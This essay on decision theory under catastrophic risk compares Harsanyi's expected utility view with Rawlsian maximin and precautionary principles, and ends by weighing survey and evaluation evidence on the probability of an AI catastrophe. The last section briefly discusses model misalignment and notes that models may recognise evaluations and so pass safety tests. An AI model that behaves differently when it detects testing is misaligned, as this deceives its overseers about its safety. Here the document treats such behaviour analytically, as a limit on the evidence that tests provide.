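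The main defence of the lexical model is practical. Steel and Bartha argue that it may be a good enough approximation and may lead to better decisions than a theory that needs precise probabilities. Stefánsson accepts that this could be true in many important cases, but he finds it very hard to believe that the true ranking of risky options has a lexical structure.

The defence works best when one option is clearly much more dangerous than the others, and it is much weaker for the three job offers. To apply the lexical rule, the person choosing has to know which offer carries the smallest risk when the risks are 1, 2 and 3 in 10 million, and small errors in the estimates could reverse the ranking. To apply expected utility theory, they need to know only that the extra risk of going to Chicago is well below 1 in 1,000. So the lexical rule can require more precise information about probabilities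 than the theory it is meant to simplify.

### When the loss is enormous but finite

Harsanyi's own rule also produces extreme caution when the possible loss is large enough. If the loss is a trillion times the gain, the break-even probability is 1/(1 + 1,000,000,000,000), or about 1 in a trillion. A passenger with these utilities would refuse a flight with a 1 in 97 million risk of death, because that is about 10,000 times the highest risk she would accept.

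Harsanyi could doubt that anyone has such utilities, because he infers utilities from what people choose. If someone pays $5 for a 1 in 1,000 chance of $1,000, he concludes that $1,000 is worth at least 1,000 times as much to that person as $5. By the same method, a passenger who crosses a busy road to buy a newspaper cannot think death is a million million times worse than going without it. This is a good reply when only her own death is at stake.

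It is less effective against disasters that affect large numbers of people, because everyday choices tell us little about how bad such disasters are. A theory that adds up utilities can easily reach a ratio of a million million to one, for example when one person gains 1 unit and 10 billion people each lose 100 units. The table below keeps that loss fixed and assumes that refusing is perfectly safe.

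| Probability of disaster | Maximin or the lexical rule | Expected utility, gain of 1 | Expected utility, gain of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 1 in 10 billion | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
| 1 in 10 million million | Refuse | Accept | Accept |

Expected utility theory still differs from the other two rules because its answer changes with both the probability and the gain. Under this theory, a risk of any finite loss is acceptable if its probability is small enough, so Harsanyi's complaint about maximin does not apply to his own rule.

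Conversely, if losses have no upper limit, then for any probability above zero, however small, some loss is large enough to make the chooser refuse. Continuity allows this, and many people find it no more acceptable than maximin. Nobody can tell by observation whether a risk is 1 in 100 billion or 1 in 10 trillion, and the chance of a mistake in the safety calculation is probably greater than either, so the decision would depend on a number that is little better than a guess.

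Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, show how hard it is to avoid such results. In their main example, a dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years, then keeps offering ten times as many years at 99.9 per cent of the previous probability. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the man has a chance of less than 1 in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and he soon dies.

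They describe a parallel problem for bad outcomes. We can illustrate it by running the trades backwards with years of misery. Someone starts with a less than 1 in 10²¹ chance of suffering 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ miserable years. Each trade divides the number of years by ten and multiplies the probability by about 1.001. Every trade looks like an improvement, but she ends up certain to suffer a year of misery, when without the trades she would almost certainly have suffered none.

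There are only three ways out. She can accept the final result, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. She can refuse one of the trades, which they call timidity. Or she can deny that a series of improvements must end in an improvement. Harsanyi's postulates rule that out, so he has to choose between recklessness and timidity. (In the case of bad outcomes the names are a little misleading, because the "reckless" person is the one who pays a heavy price to avoid a remote disaster.)

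### What a limit on utility would change

Expected utility theory is reckless, in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, if utility can fall without limit as outcomes get worse, and timid if it can't.

Suppose the utility scale runs from 0 to 1. The gain and the loss together cannot exceed 1, so the break-even probability can never be less than the gain. If the gain is 0.001, no disaster could justify refusing it when the risk is below 1 in 1,000. The limit helps much less when the gain is trivial. If the gain is a trillionth of the scale, the break-even probability can be as low as 1 in a trillion.

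The drawback of a limit is that further harm counts for almost nothing once an outcome is close to the bottom of the scale. Suppose every additional 100 million deaths halves the remaining utility. A disaster that kills 1 billion people then uses up 99.9 per cent of the scale, so one that kills 2 billion can hardly count as worse. Someone with these utilities would prefer a 10 per cent chance of 2 billion deaths to a 10.02 per cent chance of 1 billion. Few people would share that preference, and most utilitarians would reject the scale itself, because they hold that saving *n* lives is *n* times as good as saving one.

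Beckstead and Thomas add that a limit can make distant events relevant to a decision. How much another million deaths matters would depend on how close the world already was to the bottom of the scale. It might therefore depend on events in remote places or the distant past, which nobody can now affect.

Martin Smith discusses limiting the total badness of the lesser harms instead. If one headache has a utility of −1, two have −1½, three have −1¾, and so on, then no number of headaches is as bad as a death with a utility of −2. This keeps life ahead of headaches when the outcomes are certain, but it allows small risks of death because every utility is finite. The drawback is that the second person's headache counts for only half as much as the first person's.

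A limit on how bad a disaster can be prevents remote dangers from dominating every choice, but when the possible gain is large, it could also justify risks that many people would consider far too great. If outcomes are valued on a scale from 0 to 1, someone who could gain 0.1 should accept any risk below 10 per cent, even of the worst possible disaster.

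## How were Rawls's conditions turned into a precautionary rule for technology?

Regulators often have to decide about a technology before anyone knows how dangerous it is, and the precautionary principle addresses such cases. It first appeared in Sweden and West Germany in the late 1960s, and its versions differ widely in strength, as Clarke explains in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle* (2009). Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty to postpone cost-effective measures, but they can still weigh costs against benefits. Under a declaration from a 1994 European conference on the seas, even a small doubt about an activity's safety is enough to stop it if the worst case is serious enough. Applied to aviation, this rule would ground every plane, so Harsanyi's objection to maximin also applies to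 the strong versions of the principle.

In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a more limited rule, the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle. Under this rule, decision-makers should take precautions against the worst case when four conditions hold. Three come from Rawls: the likelihoods are unknown, there is little to gain from taking the risk, and the possible disaster is unacceptable. Gardiner added the fourth, that the threat must be realistic.

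Gardiner's opening example is a choice between two options. Option A will lead either to $100 or to being shot, and option B either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. Maximin selects B, and so would almost anyone who knew nothing more. But the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that A might be better if it had a 99.99999 per cent chance of paying $100 and B were almost certain to bring the slap. Suppose being shot is as bad for someone as losing $10 million. Even if B paid $50 for certain, A would have the higher expected value as long as the risk of being shot was below about 1 in 200,000. In Sunstein's version, that risk is 1 in 10 million. The example therefore supports Gardiner only because he doesn't specify the probabilities.

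He also appeals to insurance, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. People pay an affordable premium to protect themselves against a loss they couldn't afford. This illustrates the conditions about gains and losses well, but not the one about likelihoods, because insurers have good statistics on fires and car accidents. Expected utility theory explains why people buy insurance equally well.

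### Climate change and modified crops

Gardiner thinks climate change plausibly meets Rawls's conditions. The complexity of the climate makes the size, timing and distribution of the damage uncertain, and the damage could be catastrophic. The cost of stabilising emissions is large, but he describes it as manageable for the global economy, especially compared with the potential damage.

Sunstein rejects the last step. He thinks rapid cuts in emissions would make energy much more expensive and probably increase unemployment and poverty, and that no government could care "very little" about this. A cost can be manageable and still matter a great deal. Gardiner's case looks better under Rawls's 2001 wording, under which the guaranteed minimum must be quite satisfactory. A world that had paid to stabilise its emissions could be quite satisfactory even if its people would have preferred to keep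 the money.

Catriona McKinnon offers a different Rawlsian argument, summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She argues that precautions would at worst waste money, while going without them could leave a climate in which survival is very difficult. Because justice between generations gives priority to the worst-off, she holds, we should accept the possible waste. She adds that we should not impose conditions on future people that we could not have agreed to ourselves. This second argument resembles Rawls's point that people must be able to honour their agreements, and it does not need the claim that the money hardly matters. But both arguments assume that wasted money is the worst that precautions could bring.

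Gardiner also suggests applying his principle to genetically modified crops. Opponents of these crops argue that they are unlikely to provide global food security and that it can be achieved in other ways. Gardiner treats these as arguments about whether the small-gains condition holds. Clarke finds this highly implausible, because the opponents do not say that people should care little about food security. But Gardiner seems right about the second argument. The condition concerns what the risky option adds to the safe one, so if other methods could feed everyone, the crops would add little, however important food is. The first argument concerns how likely the benefit is, not how large. Someone who accepts estimates of the likelihood of benefits needs a reason for rejecting estimates of the likelihood of harm.

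Sunstein remarks that genetically modified crops now look like a badly dated example, as does nuclear power, to which the philosopher Jon Elster applied maximin in 1983. These examples show how easily people can misjudge whether a new technology meets the principle's conditions, though they don't refute the principle itself. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, goes further and denies that his principle matches our intuitions even about the central environmental cases. It uses the variety of precautions in navigation to argue that no single decision rule can capture precaution.

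### Which threats are realistic?

The realism requirement alone would not allow Harsanyi's New Yorker to fly to Chicago, because planes do crash and her death is therefore a realistic outcome. Gardiner's principle allows her to fly only because the flight fails Rawls's conditions about likelihoods and gains. Clarke notes that Gardiner, like Rawls, accepts that maximin would give the wrong answer in this case.

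The requirement that threats be realistic is meant to exclude cases like the black hole that a few critics expected from the Large Hadron Collider. Without it, anyone who could imagine a catastrophe could stop a project whose benefits were modest. Hansson (1997) had already concluded in *The Limits of Precaution* that a maximin version of the precautionary principle must exclude far-fetched possibilities, but that it is difficult to find a principled way to draw the line. Clarke reports that Gardiner admits to having made little progress on this.

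Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, explain why it is hard to decide how much evidence of harm makes something a threat. If the slightest indication is enough, every risky activity poses a threat. If substantial evidence is required, the principle no longer applies where evidence is scarce, and those are the cases people wanted it for.

The philosopher David Resnik tries to avoid this by separating plausibility from probability. He calls a threat plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as precedents, analogies or a coherent explanation of how the harm would happen, and he allows that a plausible threat may be nearly impossible. If scientists have good reason to call a disaster nearly impossible, they know something about its likelihood. Rawls's probability condition then fails, which answers Harsanyi's objection that such a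 disaster could still decide the choice. A difficulty remains with threats that have a plausible mechanism but no useful evidence about how likely they are. Deciding which of these to take seriously seems to require some judgement of likelihood, even if nobody can express it as a number.

### Precautions with their own worst cases

Hansson also concluded that precaution must be symmetrical, meaning that we must examine the dangers of a precaution as carefully as the dangers of doing without it. In his example, a lake seems to be dying. Scientists could add iron acetate, but they disagree about whether it would help, and it would harm animals that drink the water. In the table, the death of the lake has a value of −12 and the harm to the animals has a value of −5.

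| | The treatment saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 |

(The encyclopedia prints 5 in the first cell, but its later calculations require −5.)

Maximin selects doing nothing, even though the treatment looks like the precaution, because the treatment might fail and harm the animals too. Hansson accepts this as the cautious choice. Some economists prefer the minimax regret rule, which compares each option with the best one available in the same circumstances and minimises the largest shortfall. The treatment can fall short by at most 5 and doing nothing by as much as 7, so this rule selects the treatment. Under expected utility theory, the treatment is better if the probability that it would save the lake is above 5/12, or about 42 per cent, whereas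 maximin rejects it even at 99 per cent.

Gardiner's principle does not apply to the lake. Neither option guarantees an acceptable minimum, because the lake may die either way. This seems to be an advantage, since the scientists can then consider how likely the treatment is to work.

The philosopher Neil Manson developed the point about precautions further in 2002. Under his "catastrophe principle", the mere possibility that an activity will cause a catastrophe is reason enough to prevent it. As Turner and Hartzell explain, Manson compares this with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. The standard objection to the wager is that some other god might punish believers. Similarly, a precaution might itself cause a catastrophe. In Manson's example, cutting US carbon emissions under the Kyoto Protocol might cause a global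 depression, then chaos, and finally a dictatorship in America. The catastrophe principle therefore forbids the cuts as well as requiring them.

Gardiner's principle avoids this contradiction, as Clarke agrees, because it compares the worst outcomes of all the options. If an American dictatorship would be less terrible than the worst climate disaster, maximin favours the cuts. Gardiner could also dismiss the path from Kyoto to dictatorship as unrealistic. But the worst outcomes can't always be compared. Clarke mentions a choice between a policy that risks extreme warming and one that risks extreme famine, where people may have no agreed way to say which is worse. Hansson likewise held that precaution requires outcomes whose values we can compare. If the worst outcomes were equally bad, plain maximin would produce a tie, as it does when the passenger might die in either city.

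### Does expected utility theory make the principle redundant?

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Climate Change Policy?*, Bognar (2011) applies the question in the title of Harsanyi's paper to climate policy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compares Gardiner's principle with a simple utilitarian rule that treats outcomes of unknown probability as equally likely and then maximises expected utility. He finds that the two lead to the same choice wherever Gardiner's principle applies, and that the utilitarian rule also covers other cases.

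The agreement is easy to see with two possible circumstances. If each has a probability of one half, the safe option is better whenever the possible loss is larger than the possible gain, and Rawls's conditions require it to be much larger. The encyclopedia replies that equal probabilities create an illusion of control, because they replace ignorance with numbers that nobody has any evidence for. This is a fair criticism of the assumption, and the numbers also depend on how someone divides the possibilities. A disaster gets a probability of one half if the only alternative is "no disaster", but one in ten if that alternative is split into nine good outcomes.

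Bognar's conclusion can hold without equal probabilities because, under Rawls's conditions, a chooser only needs to believe that the risk exceeds a very low break-even point. A supporter of Gardiner would have to find a case where precaution is clearly right even though this weak belief is unjustified.

Bognar thinks we can capture the precautionary approach with a principle familiar from prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* claims that risk-avoidance is a better foundation for such arguments than ambiguity-aversion (aversion to unknown probabilities), and extends this claim to the precautionary principle. Both proposals let people remain especially cautious after scientists have estimated the probabilities, whereas under Gardiner's principle, reliable estimates would remove the reason for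 using maximin.

### Conflicts with other principles of choice

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that precautionary decision rules are incoherent because they contradict reasonable conditions on rational choice. Thomas Boyer-Kassem replied that Peterson's proofs assume people can compare the value of all outcomes, which they often can't do in the cases where the precautionary principle matters most. Stewart (2025) drops this assumption in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*. He describes only which options a person may choose from each set, and he also allows some likelihoods to be incomparable.

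The first rule he considers forbids whichever of two options is more likely to lead to catastrophe, and permits both if the risks are equal. For example, if two policies each carry a 3 per cent risk of disaster, the rule permits both.

| | Probability of 1 million deaths | Probability of 1 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| First policy | 1 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Second policy | 2 per cent | 1 per cent |

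The rule permits either policy, but the second is plainly better because it differs from the first only in making the worse disaster less likely. Stewart proves that the rule conflicts with this kind of reasoning in general. A defender of precaution can respond by dropping the part of the rule about equally likely catastrophes, as Stewart partly acknowledges.

His second result, which is harder to avoid, concerns a weaker rule that forbids an option only if its catastrophe is sufficiently more likely than the alternative's and neither risk is negligible. Suppose either of two trips might end in death, a poor job or an excellent job. If the considerably more dangerous trip is acceptable in even one such case, because it makes the excellent job more likely, the rule is false. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) proves similar results, which show that such rules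 are hard to combine with any trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

Stewart's objection is close to Harsanyi's complaint about continuity, but Stewart assumes less. Continuity requires that a small enough risk of disaster be worth taking for any gain, while Stewart needs only one acceptable trade. Gardiner's principle largely avoids the objection because it does not apply when the potential gain is large or when people can tell which option is more dangerous. Clarke thinks this makes the principle too narrow for most of the purposes for which people invoke precaution.

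Stewart also discusses a two-step rule that keeps some precaution. The chooser starts with a set of probabilities she considers possible. She first keeps only the options that have the highest expected utility under at least one of them, then uses Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule to choose among those. For a flight with a risk between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 100, and a break-even probability of 1 in 1,000, both flying and staying pass the first step, and the second step selects staying. The first step changes the result in the election example, where the person thought X's chance was between 40 and 60 per cent. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule alone would select a guaranteed $45 over either of the two $100 bets. But whatever X's chance is, one of the bets is worth at least $50 on average, so the first step eliminates the guaranteed payment.

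### When Sunstein accepts maximin

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, because it is likely to make people worse off. He accepts it in four situations:

- The worst cases are very bad and not improbable.
- The worst cases are highly improbable, but so bad that preventing them is worth the cost on average.
- The probabilities have "fat tails", so that very bad outcomes are more likely than merely bad ones.
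- Regulators face Knightian uncertainty and cannot assign probabilities at all.

Harsanyi could accept the first two without changing his view, since Sunstein justifies them by ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The third also relies on information about probabilities. Only Knightian uncertainty gives maximin a role that expected utility theory doesn't already fill, and Sunstein sees difficulties with using maximin there if precautions are very expensive or eliminate very large gains. He warns that some technologies offer "miracles", extraordinary benefits with a low or unknown probability, which he thinks may mirror worst cases.

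In his later article on Knightian uncertainty, Sunstein proposes that regulators who have no probabilities ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much they would lose by following maximin. Suppose that allowing a technology instead of banning it would produce anything from an annual net loss of $10 million to a net benefit of $2 billion. Maximin would require a ban. But if these were the only two possible results, a ban would be better on average only if the probability of the loss were above about 99.5 per cent. Sunstein would consider allowing the technology, provided that a loss of $10 million were not serious.

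His method needs no probabilities, but it needs a rough idea of how much better or worse the outcomes are, which he admits is not always available. He also thinks that complete ignorance of probabilities is rare. Regulators can often say that a risk is between 1 and 5 per cent, for example, and that may be enough for a decision. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it whatever the exact figure.

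Sunstein's argument from limited resources is a more serious problem for maximin. He imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or even 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards whose probabilities nobody can estimate. It faces an equal number of hazards that range from bad to extremely bad and have probabilities from 1 to 90 per cent. Eliminating any hazard is expensive. If the society follows maximin, it spends its money on the potential catastrophes, and eliminating even one of them might leave no money to prevent an extremely bad hazard that has a 90 per cent chance of occurring.

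This assumes that the society considers each hazard separately. If ten hazards could each cause human extinction and the society can afford to eliminate only three, extinction remains its worst possible outcome. Plain maximin then gives it no reason to eliminate any of them. The rule can therefore recommend ruinous spending or none at all, depending on whether officials consider the hazards one at a time or together. Hansson had warned that precaution depends in this way on how people frame a decision, and that caution in individual decisions can add up to a lack of caution overall.

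Gardiner could answer that his principle does not require ruinous spending, because people would care a great deal about what they had to give up. But people who considered each precaution separately might not notice how much they were giving up in total. Suppose each precaution costs 2 per cent of national income. People might hardly miss 2 per cent, so the small-gains condition could hold for each of fifty hazards, although eliminating all fifty would take the whole national income. The condition has to apply to the total cost of precautions, so nobody can tell whether one technology meets it without knowing what else the society needs to guard against.

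Sunstein considers strong protective measures reasonable when a catastrophe of unknown probability is possible and waiting for more information would be unwise, even if some of the measures turn out to be unnecessary. He does not conclude that regulators should abandon maximin.

### Experiments with a guaranteed floor

Sunstein finds indirect support for this middle position in experiments that the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer describe in *Choosing Justice* (1992). They asked groups of five students in the United States, Canada and Poland to discuss principles for distributing income and try to agree unanimously on one. The students, who did not yet know what their own income would be, considered four: the highest possible income for the worst-off, the highest average income, the highest average with a guaranteed floor, and the highest average with a limit on the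 gap between top and bottom. A group that wanted a floor also had to set its level. The experimenters then randomly assigned each student to an income class and paid them accordingly.

More than three-quarters of the groups chose the highest average with a guaranteed floor. Far fewer chose the highest average alone, as Harsanyi would have, and almost none chose to make the worst-off as well off as possible, the option closest to Rawls's difference principle. The result resembles Hare's proposal about a guaranteed minimum.

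These choices show what the students found fair when modest sums were at stake, not what a rational person should do about a possible catastrophe. Sunstein suggests that a sensible society might treat risks similarly, guarding against especially bad outcomes without ignoring better ones. But a group dividing money can guarantee everyone a minimum by giving more to whoever has least, while a regulator can usually only make a catastrophe less likely and must still decide how small a probability is small enough.

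## Are the probabilities of an AI catastrophe unknown in Rawls's sense?

The passenger to Chicago can look up her risk because airlines have flown a great many flights and investigators have counted the crashes. Transformative AI has no such record. No AI system has caused a catastrophe on the scale that worries people, and if one killed everyone, nobody would be left to revise the estimates.

Developers would need a very long record without a catastrophe to show that the risk is low. Suppose they had released 100 very capable systems safely. Even if each release had carried a 3 per cent risk, they would have had about a 5 per cent chance of achieving that record, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.048. To exclude a risk of 1 in 1,000 per release with similar confidence, they would need about 3,000 safe releases. The calculation also assumes that every release carries the same risk, although developers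 try to make each system more capable than the last.

Rawls, however, asked for an objective basis for probabilities, which need not be frequencies. It could be particular facts that indicate how strong the relevant tendencies are. The judgement of people who know the technology, or tests of the AI systems, might provide such a basis.

### What researchers and forecasters estimate

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports some of the newest estimates. From 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked an expert panel how probable it was that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave these answers.

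| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08 per cent | 1 per cent | 2 per cent |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1 per cent | 5 per cent | 10 per cent |

In the slow-progress scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Someone who accepted both figures for 2100, thought the two scenarios equally likely and ignored anything in between would put the risk at 6 per cent. Panel members agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether AI would ever cause a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

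Experts give much higher figures when the threshold is lower. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62 per cent probability that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 70 per cent, and the general public 35 per cent. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts in a three-round study in late 2025 gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years under business as usual. But their examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a $100 billion loss, though terrible, is hardly what Rawls meant by an outcome that people could not accept.

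Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues conducted the largest survey of AI researchers in October 2023 and published it in a journal in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that future advances in AI would end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that their median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, with the middle 90 per cent of answers running from 0 to 70 per cent.

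The mean is three times the median because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. Neither is obviously right. Someone who thought each respondent equally likely to be right would adopt the mean as her own probability, while someone who suspected the highest answers were careless would prefer the median.

Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a more recent survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. We cannot infer from this how likely any of them thought a catastrophe was, because a person might want to slow down at a probability of 1 per cent or carry on at 20 per cent.

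Older forecasts disagreed too. In a 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The two groups still disagreed after months in the tournament, which was designed partly to see whether they could persuade each other.

### Why the estimates are insecure

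Small changes in wording can produce large changes in the answers. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. These sound like nearly the same event, but the combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 10 per cent, depending on how they were asked.

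The estimates also depend on who responds. The audience at a public event at Harvard answered an adapted version of the 2023 question, and their mean before the event was 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent in the 2023 survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference mainly to who chose to attend, changes in the wording and answer format, and more than two years of progress in AI. AI researchers can select themselves too, and only about 15 per cent of those invited in 2023 took part. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, which reduces the concern that some countries or career stages, for example, were over-represented. But within every group, people with strong views about extinction could still have been more willing to answer.

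Disagreement on this scale is the most serious problem. If half the aviation statisticians put the risk of a crash below 5 per cent and many put it above 50, nobody would say the risk of flying was known. Averaging their answers would produce a precise figure without making anyone better informed. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research and may have no particular skill at forecasting.

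Individual experts differ just as widely. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the probability that AI would kill all humans within a decade above 10 per cent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 per cent without specifying a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These figures can't sensibly be averaged because they refer to different periods and conditions.

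Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them. The objection is fair if someone presents 10 per cent as a measurement. It does not show that the risk is low, since a lack of data supports 0.01 per cent no more than it supports 10 per cent. Shendruk also restates Hubinger's "within the next decade" as "by 2030", which shows how easily people change the period when they repeat the percentage.

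Even if the estimates agreed, that would not be enough to make them reliable. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and the middle 90 per cent of their answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a far narrower range than the researchers gave. But Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating their training data, which includes published surveys of experts. If so, their answers should not be counted as 241 independent opinions. Human experts' estimates also depend on one another, because experts read each other's work, though presumably to a lesser extent.

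Most of these questions also do not match a decision anyone has to make. A government considering a two-year delay needs to know how much the delay would reduce the risk. The 2023 question covered all future advances in AI, under whatever policies people eventually adopt. The comparison between slow and rapid progress is more relevant to that decision, with a difference of 8 percentage points by 2100. But this difference is not the effect of a policy, because the institute did not specify what would make progress slow. A world in which AI turned out to be technically difficult might differ in other ways from one in which governments had restrained it.

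### What tests of the models add

One can also examine the systems themselves. Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from misalignment it already knows about is low, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It adds that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment.

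METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the safeguards or the alignment training. They were not confident that METR's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

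This is closer to what Rawls wanted than a survey is, because it concerns particular facts about particular systems. How much it should lower anyone's estimate depends on what share of dangerous models the tests would catch. Suppose someone starts with a 5 per cent probability that a model is dangerous, and safe models always pass.

| Share of dangerous models that the tests catch | Probability that a model is dangerous after it passes |
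|---|---|
| 30 per cent | About 3.6 per cent |
| 90 per cent | About 0.5 per cent |
| 99 per cent | About 0.05 per cent |

If nobody knows which row applies, the probability is still uncertain by a factor of about 70 after a model passes the tests. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. If they do, the first row is more likely to apply.

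The reason Jurkovic and colleagues gave for their best guess also won't hold indefinitely. A prototype aircraft that can't leave the runway is unlikely to kill anyone in a crash, but that is little evidence about the safety of a later version that can fly. Anthropic acknowledges that capabilities and dangerous tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered the danger that AI could speed up AI research itself. METR had much more access to Anthropic's private data this time. It again agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

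So direct evaluation can support a tentative judgement about existing models over a short period, but it is much weaker evidence about the probability of a catastrophe from the more powerful systems that would count as transformative.

### Would you board this plane?

A popular argument about AI uses an aeroplane, as Harsanyi did. In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin opened an essay in the *New York Times* by asking readers to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it say there is a 10 per cent chance that it will crash and kill everyone on board. The essay then cited a 2022 survey of AI researchers in which half the respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent to human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, from future AI.

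That 2022 survey, the predecessor of the 2023 one, had 738 participants. The 10 per cent figure was the median answer to a question about humans' inability to control advanced AI. The median answer to the broader question about AI advances in general was 5 per cent. An event cannot be more probable than a broader one that includes it, so something about the wording or the respondents must explain at least part of the difference. If the sentence about the engineers had been based on the broader question, its figure would have been 5 per cent.

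Harsanyi made the risk tiny so that refusing to fly would look foolish. The essay reverses this by making the risk large. The passenger in the earlier example would accept a risk of death of up to 1 in 1,000 for the better job. If half the engineers put the risk at 10 per cent, the other half put it at zero, and she trusts both halves equally, her risk is 5 per cent, or 50 times her limit. To board, she would have to be more than 99 per cent confident that the worried engineers were wrong and the others right. She should therefore stay at home under both expected utility theory and maximin. The comparison does not support maximin over Harsanyi's rule, because it relies on a probability that is plainly too high for her to accept.

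The comparison's force comes from treating 10 per cent as an estimate that deserves some weight. Anyone who relies on it therefore cannot consistently hold that the probability of an AI catastrophe is completely unknown.

The engineers' 10 per cent also deserves more weight than the researchers', because the engineers know the design of the plane on the runway, whereas the researchers were judging systems that nobody had built. Neither the survey nor the comparison covers what the passengers would gain from the trip. Most people imagine an ordinary journey, and would answer differently if the plane were carrying them away from a war. Still, the comparison helps to counter the opposite mistake of dismissing a risk because half the experts think it is small.

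### How improbable must a disaster be?

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) has a better argument for the same caution. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, he proposes the rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Harsanyi could accept this rule, since the break-even probability also falls as the loss grows but never reaches zero.

Price infers that people who want to dismiss the risk from AI must be far more certain than people who want to take it seriously, because wrongly dismissing the danger would be much worse than wrongly investigating it. He criticises an editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Leading researchers disagreed about the danger, and in his view the editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss it with the required certainty.

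Price also suggests 1 in 10 million as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that threatened the whole species. This is roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight, given about 100,000 flights a day and about three serious accidents a year. Meeting this standard would involve a heavy burden of proof. Suppose someone thinks the risk is either 5 per cent, as the median researcher said in 2023, or zero. To bring her overall probability below 1 in 10 million, she would have to give the 5 per cent figure less than a 1 in 500,000 chance of being right. Hardly anyone could justify that much confidence about a new technology.

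But Price's figure is much less secure than his rule. A rate per flight has no clear equivalent for AI, where the relevant unit might be a model, a year or the whole transition. The choice of unit matters because even if the risk on each flight is tiny, at three accidents a year aviation as a whole is nearly certain to have a serious accident within any decade. The acceptable risk also depends on what people stand to gain, which Price leaves out. His rule is about which risks deserve attention, and a risk that deserves a great deal of attention can still be worth taking.

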